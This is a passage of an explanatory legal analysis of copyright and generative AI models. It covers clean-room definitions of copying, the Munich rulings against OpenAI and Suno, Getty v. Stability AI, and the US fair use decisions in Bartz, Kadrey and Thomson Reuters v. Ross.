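Writing out a French translation of an English novel from scratch might take 3 million bits (the figures here are invented). A program that starts from the English novel has to specify only the translator's choices, which might take 500,000. The similarity would be the difference, 2.5 million bits, even though the two texts share almost no words. For another novel that shares only a theme with the English one, starting from the English one might save a hundred bits. By simpler measures, such as the number of letters one would have to change, the translation would look unrelated to the original.

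A court must separate ideas from expression before applying the method, because the defendant's program may use the ideas in x without penalty. The measured similarity is therefore lower if the judge classifies a novel's detailed plot as an idea than if the judge classifies it as expression. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge this. They want to make the final comparison more objective and leave the filtering to courts. Their framework also doesn't yet cover randomized programs, which is a limitation for language models that draw their tokens at random.

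A second approach focuses on who is to blame for a copy. It is named after the clean room, an engineering practice that played a part in *Altai*. After learning that one of its programmers had copied code from Computer Associates, Altai had other programmers rewrite the affected parts without seeing that code, and the court found that the new version did not infringe. Cohen (2026) applies the idea to generative models in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*.

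Imagine training the model again after removing a copyrighted work c and everything derived from it. This is the clean room. A user who rarely produces a copy of c there is blameless, since the model has never encountered the work and any copy would have to come from the user or from luck. Cohen's definition requires that such a user rarely produce a copy with the real model either:

if P(copy in the clean room) ≤ β, then P(copy with the real model) ≤ κ

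If a user pastes in a page of a novel and asks the model to repeat it, the model would produce a copy even in the clean room, so the definition offers no protection. But if a user asks for a story about a school for wizards and receives a page of *Harry Potter*, the fault lies with the model, because it almost certainly would not have produced that page in the clean room.

Cohen developed this definition because an earlier one has a serious gap. In 2023 Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed "near access-freeness", which compares the real model with a safe one trained without access to c:

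P(copy of c from the real model) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(copy of c from the safe model)

If k is 3, the real model can be at most eight times as likely as the safe one to produce a copy in response to a given prompt. Cohen proves that a model can meet this condition and still reveal its training data a few bits at a time over many prompts. In one construction, the model can reproduce a copyrighted work verbatim from a prompt containing only the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

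Differentially private training limits how much any one item in the training data can influence the model. Cohen proves that it satisfies the clean-room definition if developers first remove duplicates, which for copyright purposes include derivative works as well as identical files. Cohen accepts that nobody could realistically assemble enough such data to train a large general-purpose model, though it may be practical in narrower settings.

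Cohen's definition also takes the legal line between ideas and expression as given. It uses one function that returns a work's ideas and another that returns everything substantially similar to the work, and nobody ever computes either. Cohen considers this an advantage because the proofs hold wherever courts draw the line. But a developer building the clean room would have to know which training texts derive from which others.

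Whether ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* counts as copying depends on whether a detailed plot summary is a derivative work. If it is, the clean room excludes Wikipedia's article on the novel along with the novel itself. A model trained there couldn't recount the plot, so the copying would be attributed to ChatGPT. If it isn't, the article stays in the training data, a clean-room model could learn the plot from it, and ChatGPT's summary would not be copying.

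## Court rulings on whether a model contains a copy

A Munich court has held twice that a model contains copies of works it memorized. A London court held that an image model contained no copies of the photographs used to train it. These are all trial court rulings, and they conflict less than their results suggest, because the London claimant made a different argument and had weaker evidence. No US court has decided whether a model contains copies.

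### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, which licenses music in Germany on behalf of composers and lyricists, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that on November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court granted most of GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. The court dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

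According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, the court found two separate infringements, one in the lyrics memorized inside GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the other in the lyrics in the chatbot's answers. The first finding was new and, on this reasoning, OpenAI could infringe by keeping the model on a server, even if nobody ever asked it for a lyric.

OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on the lyrics, and ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple prompts. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the court's finding that the probabilities the models gave to the tokens of the memorized text were "often close to 100%".

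As with passages from books, small differences in the probability of each token matter a great deal near 100 percent. If a model gives each token of a 200-token lyric a probability of 99 percent, its chance of reciting the whole lyric is 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per token, the chance is 82 percent. But once a chorus has appeared in the answer, a model can repeat it by copying from the text so far, as the experiments on induction heads showed. High probabilities in the first verse are therefore better evidence of what the weights store than high probabilities in the second chorus.

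A 2001 EU directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The court held that a model's parameters are one such form, even if they store the lyrics only as probability values.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a two-part critique of the ruling, argues that the case was really about outputs, because the act that matters legally is producing an answer too close to a lyric. The second part adds that GEMA obtained its screenshots by highly specific prompting. The court considered the prompts simple, and Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports its view that such prompts do not make the user liable for what the model produces.

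An order against the outputs alone would probably have protected the lyricists from most of the harm, without requiring the court to decide what the weights contain. But such an order would not help an author whose book people can extract from a model that anyone can download.

### Getty's photographs in Stable Diffusion

Stability AI's model Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written descriptions. The photo agency Getty Images sued the company in London, but dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that any of it had taken place in the UK. Getty argued instead that the model was itself an "infringing copy", and relied on a rule against importing or dealing in such copies.

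Judge Joanna Smith of the High Court rejected this argument in November 2025. According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, she reasoned that the model's weights were the product of statistical patterns learned in training, and that copying during training did not make the finished model a copy. She found that the weights had never stored Getty's images, according to *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog IPKat.

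Smith accepted that an image model could memorize a picture but found that Getty had not proved it, according to ICTRecht's *Memorisation and copyright infringement*. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Getty's demonstrations, in which the company got the model to reproduce its trademark by imitating the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions. But a model tends to learn a mark as a general pattern when it appears on many pictures, so the demonstration doesn't show that the weights store any particular photograph.

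### Six melodies in Suno's model

In the second Munich case, GEMA sued Suno, a US company whose model turns text prompts into songs. The case concerned the music but not the lyrics of six compositions, including "Rasputin", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". On July 31, 2026, the chamber that had decided the OpenAI case ruled largely in GEMA's favor.

According to a summary published by Conventus Law, Suno trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including all six songs. It got them from YouTube by bypassing a restriction on downloads. Software then cut the audio into tokens. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets €250,000 penalty per breach* describes these as segments of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds that record features such as volume and timbre. The software also rounded the values to a limited set of levels, a step called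 quantization. For example, if the levels are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, 0.13 becomes 0.1 and the remaining 0.03 is lost.

Suno argued that its weights held only learned patterns and had no room for even 1 percent of the training data. The court replied that GEMA had claimed only that the model stored six songs. This is a good answer, because a model without room for its whole training set can still store part of it, just as a language model can have room for thousands of novels.

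To show that the model had memorized the songs, GEMA gave it their lyrics and titles and named a musical style, but included nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times per song, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026). The court accepted that lyrics restrict the music a little, because a stressed syllable has to fall on a stressed beat, but the same words could go with an entirely different tune. The court reasoned that if the model produced the original melody, the melody must have come from the model.

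GEMA's prompts identified each song but contained none of its notes. In that respect, GEMA's evidence is better than the usual test on books, in which researchers give the model fifty tokens of the text.

The repeated attempts are a weaker point, because someone who tries 176 times and submits the closest match has had 176 chances of a coincidence. Suppose that one output in a thousand resembled the song by luck. The chance of getting at least one such output would then be

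1 − 0.999¹⁷⁶ ≈ 16%

The judges compared the songs note by note and ruled out chance, which seems reasonable if a whole melody matches. A control like the one researchers use for books would directly measure how often such matches happen by chance. Someone could give the model the lyrics of songs released after its training and count how often it produces their melodies.

Suno also complained that GEMA had provoked the results. The court distinguished open-ended prompts from ones that push a model toward a particular output. It held that repeating the same prompt does not steer the model, because the input, the weights and the probabilities stay the same. This is mathematically correct, since repeated attempts raise the chance that an unlikely output appears at least once, but not its chance of appearing on any one attempt.

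### The comparison with MP3 and JPEG files

In its OpenAI ruling, the Munich court had said that the model incorporated the lyrics "completely". The court could not say the same of Suno's model, because audio models discard detail by design. It therefore asked what the model had kept of each song rather than how much.

The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which leaves out sounds that people can't perceive. An MP3 of "Rasputin" is still a copy of the song, although much of the original recording is missing. They also compared the model to a progressive JPEG, in which the information about any part of the picture is scattered through the file. These comparisons counter the objection that a copy can't be incomplete or spread out.

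The MP3 comparison is less convincing about retrieval, because an MP3 player produces the same song every time, while Suno's model may need 176 attempts. Suno argued that a reproduction requires a stable storage state that someone can address directly and read repeatedly, whatever the context. The court found that the weights meet this condition for anyone with full access to them, and added that the law does not require repeatable playback. The weights stay the same between attempts. The output varies because of random draws, and fixing the random numbers would normally produce the same song each time.

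GEMA lost one of its claims because of the number of attempts a user might need. Under German law, a company makes a work "available to the public" only if people can get it at a time of their choosing, and the court was not satisfied that a user who might need 176 prompts can do so. GEMA won under a broader right of communication to the public, because Suno held the songs ready for retrieval by offering the model.

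Conventus Law points out that Suno's direct liability depended on findings both that the model had memorized the songs and that it produced them in response to open-ended prompts. If a model produces a song only when a user steers it toward that song, the company's liability would need a separate assessment, so future defendants will probably argue about whether a prompt was open-ended.

### Why Munich and London disagree

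The three cases differed in several ways at once:

| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty v. Stability AI* | *GEMA v. Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs | Six compositions |
| Claimant's argument | The model contains the lyrics | Training on the images made the model an infringing copy | The model contains the songs |
| Evidence of memorization | Lyrics in answers to simple prompts; high token probabilities | None that proved it | Matching melodies from prompts without musical instructions |
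| Is the model a copy? | Yes | No | Yes |

The legal rules explain only part of the difference. GEMA relied on the right to control reproduction, and Getty on the rule about infringing copies. But UK law also treats electronic storage as copying, and Smith accepted that an infringing copy need not be a physical object. Stability AI therefore could not have won on the unusual format of its model's weights alone.

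Getty argued, in effect, that a model made by copying is itself a copy, while GEMA argued that particular songs were still in the model. A court can reject Getty's argument and accept GEMA's without contradicting itself, because a model trained on copied works may or may not contain copies of them.

The models may also have differed in what they had memorized. Repetition in training data is one of the best-established causes of memorization, and a hit song appears on the internet far more often than most stock photographs, so Stable Diffusion may have memorized few of Getty's pictures. This is a guess, because Getty's failure to prove memorization doesn't show that there was none.

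MediaLaws also gives the difference in evidence as a reason not to treat the rulings as direct opposites. The Munich judges could compare an output with a lyric or a melody and see that they matched, but Smith had no similar proof that the model had memorized a particular photograph.

The courts still describe weights differently. Smith contrasted statistical patterns with stored copies, while the Munich court held that statistical values can store a copy. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could regenerate one of its photographs almost exactly, Smith would have had to decide whether the model's patterns amounted to a stored copy of it. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that patterns come at every level of detail, which suggests that the Munich court's description is better. But Smith may still have been right about the model and evidence before her.

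### The text-mining exception and the EU's highest court

A model may contain a copy that the law permits. EU countries must have a copyright exception that lets people copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines such mining as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". OpenAI and Suno relied on this exception.

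In the Suno case, the Munich court accepted that the exception can cover copies needed to prepare training data, such as format conversions and backups. But it held that a song kept in the finished weights is no longer being kept for analysis. Mondaq reports similar reasoning in the OpenAI case. The exception also did not apply to Suno because it had bypassed YouTube's download restriction, so its access to the recordings wasn't lawful.

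The court then said that if current technology can't prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Since all large generative models memorize some of their training data, this would leave very little of an exception that the court had just applied to AI. The court could have decided the case more narrowly, by excluding only the copies of works that a model has memorized.

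Neither Munich ruling is final. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI ruling was under appeal and that Suno could still appeal. The Munich court considered the case law clear enough, so it refused Suno's request to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority on EU copyright law. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

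The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the issue in *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25). Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's news articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice two questions about training and two about the answers.

On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, advised them not to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that there was no evidence Google had trained on these articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. In case the judges disagree, he added that the text-mining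 exception generally permits training on protected works. This is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's suggestion that the exception may not cover such training.

However, Szpunar warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. His opinion also does not bind the judges, and they were still deliberating in November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. If they follow his advice, they will probably leave memorization to a later case.

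Most of the opinion's practical advice concerns copying that doesn't depend on the weights. Gemini can fetch an article from the web and use it to write an answer. Szpunar proposes asking whether the chatbot got around a barrier such as a paywall, and whether the answer only reports the article's facts or recognizably reuses its expression. Reuse counts if the reader no longer needs the original. A publisher could therefore object to a close imitation of its article, but could not claim exclusive rights to the news it reports.

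### Derivative works in the United States

Some early US plaintiffs argued, much as Getty did, that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything it was trained on. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) cite two federal rulings in California that rejected this argument, *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023) and *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a court also dismissed the claim that every output of a model trained on the plaintiffs' books is an infringing derivative work.

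These rulings fit the principle that a derivative work must incorporate some portion of the original. A model that has learned only general facts about English from a novel contains none of the novel's expression. If the argument had succeeded, a model would infringe the copyright in every book in its training data, even if it couldn't reproduce a sentence from any of them.

Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026 that no US court had yet addressed whether a model that can recite a novel contains a copy of it, although more than a hundred suits over generative AI were pending. The Munich court left open whether weights are reproductions under US law. It applied US law to Suno's training, but based its decision on the downloads, conversions and backups.

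Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented defendants in several of these suits, including *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He discloses this in the paper and adds that he was not working for any clients as of July 2026.

### Is memorized text a copy?

The law professor Oren Bracha thinks that what a model learns from a book is information that copyright doesn't protect. According to Haviv and colleagues, he objects that Cooper and Grimmelmann focus on the physical side of copying, while copyright is concerned with expression. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model's exact recitation of a text refutes this. A model that reproduces a page of *1984* has kept Orwell's wording, which is expression by any definition.

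A defender of Bracha could reply that wording inside a file communicates nothing until someone reads it. Other scholars cited by Haviv and colleagues similarly argue that a purely technical reproduction does not use a work "as a work". This is a good reason to excuse some copies, and US courts have often found fair use when expression never leaves a computer system. But it is a weaker reason to deny that a copy exists, because the test in Section 101 is whether people could perceive or reproduce a work from an object with the help of a machine, not whether anyone has.

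Haviv and colleagues accept that a model encodes information about its training data, and cite mathematical work showing that some learning tasks require this. But they deny that recoverable information is necessarily a copy. They argue that an encrypted PDF contains as much information as a readable one, yet arguably isn't a copy if nobody has the key. They also mention a deleted file that a specialist could still reconstruct from a hard drive, and images that researchers reconstruct from brain scans of people who saw them. Such scans contain information about the image, but this doesn't establish that the brain contains a copy of it.

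In their view, extraction attacks are more like these reconstructions than like opening a PDF. The results are unreliable, and the attackers use prior knowledge. For example, the researchers who extracted passages from *The Great Gatsby* supplied text from the novel.

The comparison with brain scans is the easiest to answer, because a decoding program trained on many other images fills in what the scan leaves out. The software that runs a language model contains no such learned information, so when the model reproduces a novel, whatever the prompt doesn't supply must come from the weights or from luck. The encrypted PDF is a closer comparison, but the prompt then serves as the key, and for the first Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B that key was "Mr. and Mrs. D".

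Haviv and colleagues' argument is stronger for text that is hard to recover. Llama 3.1 70B seems to have memorized far more of *The Da Vinci Code* than anyone could realistically extract. Like the deleted file, the rest of the memorized text appears to be stored, but nobody can practically read it.

Haviv and colleagues also stress the user's part in producing a copy. They cite a US decision that owning a machine which others use for illegal copying does not by itself make someone directly liable. That seems a fair point about who is responsible for an output, but it doesn't settle what the weights contain, because the developer had finished training them before the user typed anything.

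Lemley and Cooper think the US statute and cases offer little help with an object that might or might not produce a given work. They therefore expect courts to take a functional approach, probably finding that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* similarly proposes that a copy exists only when someone can perceive the work through normal use of the medium.

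By this test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains the first Harry Potter book but not *Sandman Slim*. Suno's songs are harder to classify, because entering the same prompt four times is easy, while entering it 176 times is tedious but requires no skill. The test would help developers in most disputes over books, since most books are hard to extract, and it would have helped Lemley's past clients. But Cooper helped write the broader definition of memorization with Grimmelmann, and Cooper and Lemley call the functional test's result unsatisfying and present the test as a prediction about current law, not as the best policy.

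One objection to the functional test is that its answer could change while the weights stay the same. A model might start to contain a copy when someone publishes a better prompt, and might stop when its developer adds a filter. Cooper and Grimmelmann's comparison with the scrolls from Vesuvius suggests instead that the text was there before anyone could read it. A defender of the test can reply that section 101 refers to what people can perceive or reproduce, so the available technology has to matter. Courts could also ignore filters and test the weights alone, though better prompts could still change the answer.

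### What depends on the answer

If a model contains a copy of a book, anyone who copies the model also copies the book. This matters most for open-weight models, which thousands of people may download. A developer might win a fair use defense for the copies it made in training and still have to defend distributing weights that contain a novel. A filter on the developer's website would not help, because people who download the weights can run them without it.

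Whether a model contains a copy also affects which country's law applies. Suno trained its models in the United States but stored them on servers in Germany, and the Munich court found that storing them there was a separate reproduction. A company could therefore train a model where the law permits it and still infringe copyright by storing the model in another country. GEMA could also challenge the US training before the Munich court, but only under a special rule for collecting societies.

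Whether a model contains a copy can also affect the remedy a court orders. As Bristows describes the injunction, Suno may not store the six songs in its models or offer a model trained on them in Germany. The penalty is up to €250,000 per breach. A filter that blocked the songs from reaching users might satisfy an order about outputs, but not an order about storage. To comply with the storage order, Suno would have to train a new model without the songs, remove them from the existing one, or withdraw it. Removing them completely without damaging the model's other abilities may be difficult, as the curvature edit on OLMo-2 showed.

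The injunction covers six songs and does not require Suno to destroy a model that no longer contains them. US law allows harsher orders. Under section 503 of the Copyright Act, a court may order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to make them, such as molds and master recordings. A plaintiff could therefore ask a court to order the destruction of a model that produces infringing copies, even if the model is not itself a copy.

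A court would not have to order the model destroyed. Destroying a large model because it memorized one novel would also destroy much that nobody owns, including information about grammar, facts and methods. A judge could instead award damages or give the developer time to remove the novel. But the possibility of destruction would give an author considerable bargaining power against a company that depends on one model. It would be much less useful against an open-weight model, because an order to the developer wouldn't delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

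## US fair use rulings and the argument that training is learning

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that companies' use of authors' books to train language models was fair use. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that a company's use of a competitor's text to train a legal search tool was not. The California judges disagreed about whether training resembles human learning, but both found the training highly transformative. In all three cases, the purpose of the copying, what users received and the effect on the market mattered much more than how the program worked internally.

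Whether models learn ideas or reproduce text matters to fair use mainly under the first factor, the purpose and character of the use. The copying looks transformative if training extracts only things nobody owns, such as grammar, facts and common plots, but if it captures what makes a novel worth reading, the developer has a weaker argument that its purpose differs from the novel's.

### Is training like reading?

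In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, three authors sued Anthropic over the books it had used to train Claude. The authors themselves argued that training a model on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they could therefore forbid it. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. People may have to pay for a copy of a book, he wrote, but making them pay each time they read it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing "would be unthinkable".

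The authors also argued that Anthropic intended its models to memorize the creative elements of their books. Alsup considered this the same as their previous argument. He reasoned that someone could memorize the modern classics and then write in a blend of their styles without infringing copyright, because section 102(b) does not protect concepts or methods.

That is true of the new writing, but it doesn't address the memorized text. Someone who types out a novel from memory and sells it infringes copyright. A company can also copy a file of weights and sell it, which nobody can do with a reader's memory. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* criticizes Alsup for giving little reason to call training transformative beyond its purpose of generating new text and his comparison with an aspiring writer.

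Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta over its Llama models. A group of law professors supporting them argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta had used the books for their ordinary purpose. Chhabria disagreed. A model predicts a missing word, adjusts itself according to whether it was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times. "This is not how a human reads a book," he wrote. He added that a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, while Meta had built a tool that anyone can use to write, translate or program.

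Both judges found training transformative, but one treated it as a kind of learning and the other denied that it resembles reading. The comparison therefore can't have been essential to the result. Both relied on the difference between a book, which people read for entertainment or education, and a program that produces new text on request.

The US Copyright Office rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning as a defense in its report of May 9, 2025. Skadden's *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use* (2025) explains that the Office called this argument "mistaken", along with the argument that training is inherently transformative because it has no expressive purpose. In the Office's view, models absorb "the essence of linguistic expression", and even for people, wanting to learn does not excuse every kind of copying. The R Street Institute, a think tank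 that defends the comparison, quotes the Office's example of someone who copies all the books in a library.

This example is a good reply because the comparison describes what happens after a developer has made its copies. But the Office's report doesn't bind courts. According to Mayer Brown's *United States Copyright Office Weighs in on Fair Use Defense* (2025), the Office released it one day after the dismissal of the Librarian of Congress, and in "pre-publication" form, unlike the two earlier reports in the series.

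The R Street Institute also argues that nobody can view a work by inspecting a model's parameters, and that training is more like reading many books to understand grammar and plot than like memorizing them. That comparison may be fair for most books, but Llama 3.1 70B memorized much of the first Harry Potter book.

### What Meta took from the books

Chhabria came closest to asking what a model extracts from its training text. Under the second factor, the nature of the work, Meta argued that it had used the books only for their "functional elements". It relied on two older cases in which video game companies copied a console maker's code to learn how to make compatible products. The Ninth Circuit thought their fair use defenses were likely to succeed because the companies copied the code only to reach the parts that copyright doesn't protect.

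Chhabria used Meta's own description of training to reject the argument. Meta had said that its models collect statistics on word order, word frequency, grammar and syntax. Chhabria answered that choosing and ordering words is how people express their ideas, so the statistics are a product of creative expression. He contrasted language models, which need good prose, with Google Books, whose search function would work equally well on books full of gibberish.

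The gibberish test is useful because a judge can apply it without knowing anything about weights or activations. It shows that Meta's use depended on the quality of the writing, but not that Llama kept any particular author's expression. For example, a model can learn from a novelist's sentences that English adjectives usually come before their nouns, a pattern no novelist owns.

Alsup similarly accepted that Anthropic had chosen books for their expressive qualities. In an internal document, the company praised "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". Both judges decided the second factor in favor of the authors, but this didn't change either result. Chhabria observed that this factor has rarely mattered much in fair use cases.

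### Memorized text that users don't receive

Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized the authors' books almost verbatim and held "compressed" copies of them. He was ruling on Anthropic's request for summary judgment (a decision without a trial), so he had to resolve factual doubts in the authors' favor. He still found that the training was fair use. He reasoned that if training reasonably required copies inside the model, those copies also served a transformative purpose.

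The absence of infringing outputs was crucial to this conclusion. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their work, and Anthropic had installed software that filtered prompts and answers. Alsup compared the filters to Google's limits on snippets in Google Books. He wrote that the authors would have a different case if infringing text reached users, and that they could still bring such a case later.

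Filters don't always work. Within months of the ruling, researchers extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the plaintiffs in *Bartz* wrote that book, so the result doesn't contradict Alsup's findings, but it suggests that another author could bring the different case he described.

In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama recite its training text and got no more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books, which would be 0.05 percent of a 100,000-token novel. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60 percent of tests from the Llama model most prone to reciting, but conceded that it could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Chhabria compared this with Google Books, where users could see scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16 percent of a book without significant harm to its author.

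Later research makes this finding look less secure. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a large part of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the authors suing Meta. Both results could be right, since a model might never produce a long passage in one answer but still produce hundreds of different short ones. Meta had also trained its models not to recite memorized text, which may have affected the experts' tests. But Chhabria's conclusion that nobody could use Llama to read the books depended on how the parties' experts tested it.

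### Market harm without copying

Chhabria considers the fourth factor, the effect on the market, the most important one. He described three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

- The model reproduces the book, and people read the output instead of buying it.
- The developer trains on the book without paying, so the author loses a license fee.
- The model helps people produce so many similar books that the original sells fewer copies, although none of the new books infringes its copyright.

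Neither group of authors could show the first kind of harm, and both judges held that the second doesn't count. Chhabria explained that counting it would be circular, because in every fair use case the owner could in theory have charged for the disputed use. If that lost fee were enough, nobody could ever establish fair use.

The judges disagreed about the third kind of market harm, which Chhabria calls market dilution. Alsup assumed that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing works, but he saw this complaint as no different from one about "training schoolchildren to write well". He wrote that copyright does not protect authors against competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because a child who learns to write can't produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He expects dilution to hurt news articles, gardening guides and typical romance novels more than books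 by famous authors, whose readers want that particular author.

Chhabria still ruled for Meta. The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and had no evidence of which AI-generated books competed with theirs or how many sales they had lost. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after Llama 3 was released. Chhabria stressed that his ruling affected only these thirteen authors, who had "made the wrong arguments", and predicted that authors with better evidence would often win.

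If Chhabria is right about dilution, a developer gains less by showing that its model learns ideas. A model that can only recite one romance novel competes with that novel, but the more a model has learned about how romance novels work in general, the better it can compete with all of them.

One objection to a remedy for dilution is that it would give authors some control over genres that nobody owns, when copyright leaves ideas free partly so that people can compete by using them. Chhabria replies that a model trained on books competes more effectively because its developer copied the authors' expression. He would therefore compare the market with one in which models exist but were not trained on copyrighted books.

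That comparison is reasonable in principle but would be difficult to make, because someone would have to train a second model without the books or estimate what such a model could do. Wei and colleagues made estimates of this kind for Pythia, but they estimated errors in predicting text, which are not a good measure of how well a model can write a novel that people will buy.

The two judges also differed on pirated books. Alsup held that training did not justify Anthropic's permanent library of more than seven million pirated copies, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for about $1.5 billion, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

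### A search tool that generated no text

The appeals court's case concerned a much simpler program, which generated no text of its own. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. The startup Ross Intelligence built the program as a rival to Westlaw. It answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are not under copyright.

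Ross had to teach the program which passages answered which questions (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*). A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for this purpose. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labeled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The contractor's writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passages were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

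Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in federal district court in Delaware, compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the opinions. For 2,243 of them, he found the question so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could deny the copying. In February 2025 he ruled that the copying was infringement and not fair use.

The Third Circuit affirmed his ruling on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly with it. Ross's advertisements compared the two services, and some law firms had switched to Ross. According to Sterne Kessler, Ross conceded at the hearing that its product and Westlaw were "at some level" the same to a user.

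Ross had a stronger claim than most developers that it had extracted only ideas. Its program had to learn what makes a passage relevant to a question, and it showed users only judges' words. Ross should have won if non-infringing output were enough for fair use, but it lost.

The Third Circuit had put similar weight on purpose and competition in April 2026, in a case about UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes. UpCodes had copied technical standards verbatim, but the codes had made those standards part of the law. According to Sterne Kessler, the court thought this was probably fair use because UpCodes told people what the law is and the standards' owner had not proved that the website took over its market. UpCodes was therefore likely to succeed even though it republished the text word for word, while a company that showed its users none of the text it copied lost.

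Generative models differ from Ross's program in ways that may help their developers. In 2025, Alsup had already distinguished Bibas's ruling because Ross trained a search tool to compete with another search tool. He thought a closer comparison for Claude would be a program that trained on legal texts and then wrote new ones. The developer of a general chatbot can also argue that the chatbot serves thousands of purposes, few of which compete with any particular work.

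This defense would be weaker for a specialized product. A legal chatbot that trained on Westlaw's headnotes and sold its services to Westlaw's customers would resemble Ross even if it wrote every answer in its own words. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, concludes more broadly that the case's fair use analysis should concern generative AI defendants. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider the decision, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" throughout.

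### Ideas with only a few possible wordings

The Ross case also raised the question of whether copyright protects a sentence that states a point of law. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only one or a few ways, because anyone who owned the wording would in effect own the idea. For example, there are few ways to say that a contract requires an offer and an acceptance, so whoever first wrote that sentence can't stop others from using it.

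The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), filed in support of Ross, argued that merger prevents copyright in individual headnotes. Thomson Reuters's own guidelines give this argument some support because they leave editors limited freedom. Under the guidelines, editors should describe the law accurately, include only the essential facts, generally follow the court's language and stay within 800 characters where possible.

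However, Bibas counted only headnotes that clearly differed from the opinions they summarized, so each point could be stated in at least two ways, the judge's and the editor's. This does not rule out merger, which can apply even when there are a few ways to word an idea.

The Third Circuit held that the headnotes had a "creative spark" and were copyrightable. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got the merger doctrine "spectacularly wrong" and did a disservice to fair use. A creative spark does not by itself exclude merger. If a point of law can be stated accurately in only five sentences, an editor may choose creatively among them, but a competitor still has only those five to choose from.

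This part of the ruling may affect language models more than the part about fair use, since people often ask a model for a short, accurate statement of a rule, a definition or a fact. If merger applies, the model is allowed to give the standard wording even if it memorized it from one source. If courts apply merger narrowly, a developer may have to justify copying thousands of one-sentence summaries, even though nobody owns the ideas or facts in them.

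### The arguments in the OpenAI case

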